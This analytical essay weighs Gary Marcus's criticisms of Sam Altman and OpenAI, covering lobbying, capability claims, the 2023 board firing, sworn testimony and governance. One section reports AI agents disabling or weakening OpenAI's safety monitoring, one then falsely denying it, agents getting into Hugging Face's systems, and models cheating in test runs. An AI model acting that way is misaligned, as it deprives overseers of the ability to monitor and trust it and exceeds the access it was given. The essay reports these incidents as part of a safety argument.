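Altman's best defence is that people can want regulation without supporting every bill, and can change their minds. This defence applies to most of the European lobbying, because OpenAI was arguing about how the law should treat existing products and had never promised to support all of it. It applies only partly to SB 1047, because although it is reasonable to prefer that Congress legislate rather than California, OpenAI was not backing anything in Congress that would have had the same effect.

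To defend his 2025 testimony, Altman has to say that he changed his mind. He did so openly, so double-dealing is the wrong charge. His public position now matched what his company had already been lobbying for. Still, self-interest explains the whole record at least as well as his defence does. Asking for licences put little burden on OpenAI while no law was close to requiring them, and the company resisted when lawmakers proposed binding rules.

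### The Rubik's Cube

Marcus's opening example of OpenAI overselling its technology was a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube that had sensors inside it. OpenAI's paper *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) disclosed the sensors, explaining that the cube was a modified version of a commercial one that reports how its faces are turned. The researchers also tried reading the faces with cameras alone, which worked less well. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the hand as it turned them. On the hardest scrambles, the hand succeeded 20% of the time.

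So Marcus is wrong if he means that OpenAI hid the sensors. He has a better case against the publicity, since many people watching the video would have assumed that the AI had worked out the solution and that it usually succeeded. But we can learn little from this about large language models, which work very differently.

### Had progress reached diminishing returns?

Marcus wrote in the essay that AI progress may have reached diminishing returns. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a good test of this because Epoch AI released it three months later. The best models then solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By September 2026 they solved 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026.

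Marcus hedged his warning with "may", but governments that took it seriously would have prepared for the wrong future. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, so Marcus was right to discount their forecasts a little, but he discounted them far too much. At the 2023 hearing he suggested that AGI might be 50 years away. Altman (2025) told the Senate in *Testimony of Sam Altman* that OpenAI was confident of reaching it during Trump's term.

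In one sense, Altman agrees that returns diminish. He testified that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used. If one step of improvement takes ten times the resources, the next step of the same size takes a hundred times the original amount. But he argued that each step is worth far more than the last, and that the cost of a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year. Marcus could therefore be right that each improvement takes more resources than the last and still be wrong that the improvements were running out.

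### Overrated and dangerous?

The essay's claim that large language models are unlikely ever to be safe has held up better. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that hallucinations, where a model makes things up, were "getting much better". But models still often guess when they lack the answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's October results, the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. A gap that wide suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing, which counts against the "ever" in Marcus's claim.

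Agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, give him stronger support. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, cites reports that OpenAI agents had also got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

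These cases don't show how often agents misbehave. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security firm Gray Swan, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. But a small failure rate can produce many incidents when millions of people use a system.

Marcus had warned of this in 2023, when he told Hirono that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model use the internet and write code. He wanted an outside agency to check such products for security risks before release. Altman's proposed test for models that might escape was aimed at a similar danger. After the incidents of 2026, the advice both men gave that day looks better than Altman's advice two years later.

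Marcus can consistently call the same technology overrated and dangerous, as he does in the essay, because unreliable systems are dangerous when so many people use them. He said much the same at the hearing, where he listed "inherent unreliability" and "widespread deployment" among the ingredients of a "perfect storm". A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more harm if people believe it is nearly always right, so exaggerating its abilities makes it more dangerous.

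This reply works for chatbots that make mistakes, but not for agents that break into computer systems, because a less capable agent would have failed to break in. Marcus's case for regulation doesn't depend on the claim that the technology is overrated, and is stronger without it.

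## Did Altman mislead OpenAI's board, and who can check him now?

Altman probably did mislead the board. Three of the four directors who fired him, and his former chief technology officer, have criticised his honesty in sworn testimony. A written message from the time supports their account of the safety approvals. Altman denies deceiving anyone, and no court has ruled on the question. OpenAI's directors can still dismiss him, but the last attempt failed within five days, and he now works with a board that he helped to choose.

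### The firing

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board fired Altman on a video call. Its public statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples. The vote was 4-0, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora.

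The board's silence hurt it badly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, and hundreds of them said they would go. An investment that would have let employees sell their shares also went on hold. Five days after the firing, the board voted to bring Altman back, with Sutskever's support. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley then left the board.

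### What Marcus had to go on

When Marcus wrote his essay, the fullest account of the firing came from Toner, on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

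The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI released the chatbot as a research preview and few people at the company expected it to be a hit. Her other two examples are much more serious, but in 2024 the public mostly had to take her word for them.

Marcus could also draw on complaints from departing safety staff. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment Team, which was set up to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

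In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team actually got between 1% and 2%, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. OpenAI disputes this. The company had promised to spread the computing power over four years, so a low figure at the start would not by itself break the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. According to the magazine, when Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him that the commitment had never been realistic. If that is right, OpenAI used a promise it could not keep to attract and retain safety researchers.

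OpenAI closed a second safety team later in 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on it, told the court that the team considered the risks of AI that matches human abilities, and that she left because she saw no other role at OpenAI where she could do such work. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But her evidence is about the company's priorities, and a chief executive can favour products over safety research without lying to anyone.

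### The memos and the safety approvals

The New Yorker's reporters also read the memos that Sutskever had secretly sent to three other directors in the autumn of 2023. He and like-minded colleagues had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanations. One memo opens with a list of Altman's alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying". In a deposition, Sutskever said his document was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The magazine's higher figure may include a separate memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

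The magazine said the memos contained no "smoking gun". Many of the incidents are small, such as Altman allegedly offering the same job to two people. Small incidents like these matter only if there were many, and outsiders can't check most of them.

The claims about safety approvals are more serious and easier to check. The New Yorker reported that in December 2022 Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved a range of features in GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without finishing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned the release during many hours of briefings.

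Another dispute arose in 2023 over the GPT-4 Turbo model. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The New Yorker, drawing on Sutskever's memos, reports that Altman had cited Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. When Murati checked with Kwon on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told the magazine the matter was "not a big deal".

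Kwon's message is the best piece of evidence against Altman. Kwon wrote it before the firing and the lawsuit, and he is still an OpenAI executive, so he had no obvious reason to make Altman look bad. The message shows that what Altman told Murati was wrong, but not that Altman knew it was wrong, since he could have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon. But if the account of the GPT-4 meeting is also accurate, Altman had wrongly reported a safety clearance twice in about a year, and both mistakes would have helped OpenAI release products sooner. It is possible that both were innocent misunderstandings, but not very likely.

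David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk's side, which was paying him $1,500 an hour. He said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts, but his point is hard to dispute at a charity whose stated purpose is to make AI safely.

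### What the witnesses swore to

Sutskever told the court he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner testified that no single event led to the firing. The directors were worried about a pattern that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

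Murati is the fourth witness, but the four accounts are not fully independent. She gave Sutskever material for his memos, which went to Toner and McCauley. Still, Toner and McCauley had their own reasons to doubt Altman, since Toner had asked for the GPT-4 paperwork herself and McCauley had heard about India from an employee.

Some of the witnesses also had reasons to dislike Altman or to profit from his troubles. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he came back, and Sutskever and Murati have both started AI companies. But Sutskever also had a strong reason to protect OpenAI, because he owned a stake worth about $7bn.

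Sutskever changed sides within days and said he regretted his part in the firing, as Altman's defenders can point out. But he didn't tell the court that his accusations were false. He said he had feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He also criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and taking poor legal advice. Those criticisms are good reasons to think that the board handled the firing badly, but they have little bearing on whether Altman misled it.

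### Altman's reply

Altman rejected all of this under oath. Musk's lawyer, Molo, first asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he said, "I think so." Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. When Molo listed the four witnesses, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. The Mendocino Voice reported that he blamed the firing on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His most direct denial was "I was not trying to deceive the board," quoted in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

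That denial is about his intentions, while the board had accused him of a lack of candour. Directors can't do their job if they don't know about an unfinished safety review, whether their chief executive hid it or forgot to mention it.

Altman gave the New Yorker a more personal explanation, saying he had been "too much of a conflict avoider", particularly when he was starting out. This is believable and fits several of the stories, because someone who hates disappointing people may well offer the same job to two of them. But it is more a reason he might mislead people than evidence that he didn't. Whatever his motive, the directors couldn't rely on what he told them.

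Bret Taylor has testified that Altman has been "forthright", but Taylor joined the board only as part of the deal that brought Altman back. He therefore can't contradict Toner and McCauley about what Altman told them before the firing. At most, his testimony shows that Altman has been more forthright with the new board than he was with the old one.

### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors made an inquiry into their allegations a condition of leaving. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, and in March 2024 it announced the results in about 800 words on its website. By OpenAI's account, the lawyers attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust", not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the board had been entitled to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

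This does not fully clear him, because a board can have good reason to fire someone it is not required to fire. The summary also included no finding on whether Altman had told the directors the truth. One person close to the inquiry told the New Yorker that it "did not conclude that Sam was a George Washington cherry tree of integrity".

Nobody can check the summary against the full findings, because WilmerHale never wrote a report. The lawyers briefed Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, in person. Six people close to the inquiry told the magazine that it seemed designed to limit transparency, and some said the investigators had at first failed to contact important figures. An employee the lawyers interviewed said they cared about the days around Altman's firing, "not the history of his integrity". Taylor called the review "thorough and independent"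 and said the spoken briefings had left "no need for a formal written report". Some of the lawyers involved defended it as careful and comprehensive.

The anonymous critics may have had grudges, but OpenAI could have settled the argument by publishing a report on its review. Uber set a good precedent in 2017, when it released a 13-page summary of an outside law firm's inquiry before its chief executive resigned. OpenAI had more reason than Uber to publish, because it is controlled by a charity and had fired its leader over concerns about his candour. Since it published no report, the review is weak evidence that Altman was honest.

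### What the jury decided

Musk's lawsuit was about a different alleged deception. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help, and had misused $38m he donated to support a research charity. He wanted the judge to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit, remove both men, and order the defendants to pay its charitable arm more than $130bn. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, had sued only after failing to get control of it, and was trying to hurt a competitor to his own AI business.

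Altman told the court that the accusation of stealing a charity was hard to "wrap my head around", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He argued that only a for-profit business could have raised enough money. Sutskever, who did so much damage to Altman on the question of honesty, helped him here by testifying that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

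On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (WMOT, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

The News explained that the jurors had to settle the deadline first, so the case ended before they could consider anything else. The jurors did not rule on Altman's honesty towards either Musk or the board, so he can't fairly call his win a vindication.

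### Did he choose his own board?

Marcus wrote in the essay that Altman had rebuilt the board "largely to his liking". Altman's text to Nadella during the crisis supports this claim. He proposed "bret, larry summers, adam as the board and me as ceo", and added that Bret would handle the investigation. Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo became the board, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the WilmerHale review. Altman also testified that he would return only if a new board that "would work with me" replaced the old one.

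Altman did not get everything he wanted. He lost his own seat until March 2024, he had to accept the inquiry, and one director, D'Angelo, had voted to fire him. Microsoft also had a say. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. Marcus's "largely" is still fair, and if anything cautious, because Altman had proposed both the directors who would supervise him and the man who would run the inquiry into his conduct.

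### Who can remove him now?

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that this was important. On paper, the board still can. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charity became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The foundation owns about 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft does, but it alone appoints the company's directors and it can remove them. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive.

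The weakness is that the foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. As of April 2026, all but one of them also sat on the company's board, according to the New Yorker. Altman is one of them. When Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman avoided answering at first, and eventually said he had "no present intent" to do it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have more independence. They supervise charities, and OpenAI made commitments to both of them before it restructured. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify Delaware before major changes to its governance. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but they don't choose its chief executive, and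 they can act only on what they find out.

Outside assessors could help with that. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each can examine what its agreement covers and publish its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor working on model releases might well notice if an executive wrongly said that a model had passed a safety review, something Toner had to find out by asking for the paperwork.

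The essay's headline called Altman one of the most powerful people on Earth. His formal power is modest for the head of such a valuable company. He has no controlling block of shares, unlike Mark Zuckerberg, whom Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote. Altman's power comes from the employees, investors and partners who think OpenAI needs him, and in November 2023 they overturned a unanimous vote to fire him in five days. That makes the headline defensible, but this kind of power can disappear quickly. If Altman lost the support of his staff and Microsoft, the directors could fire him again, and this time the decision would probably last.

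### The calls of 2026

After the New Yorker's investigation, Marcus asked for outside review of Altman's decisions. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asked if readers would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" whether to release a model that could help someone carry out a massive biological attack or cyberattack. The foundation's safety committee is supposed to prevent that, but it relies on OpenAI to tell it about the risks, as the old board did.

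Insiders are therefore still essential, because almost everything the public knows about Altman's dealings with the old board came from people who worked with him. In the autumn of 2026, House Democrats discussed OpenAI's whistleblowers in a letter.

On 4 September Marcus went much further than asking for a review, calling for a pause at OpenAI and for new leaders to replace Altman and Brockman. The sworn testimony is a serious argument for replacing Altman, because a board can't supervise a chief executive whose word it doubts. It offers less support for replacing Brockman, since the witnesses talked mainly about Altman. A pause has to be argued for separately, on whether OpenAI's systems are safe, because a more honest chief executive would still be selling the same models. OpenAI did not pause, and by November it was selling GPT-6.2.
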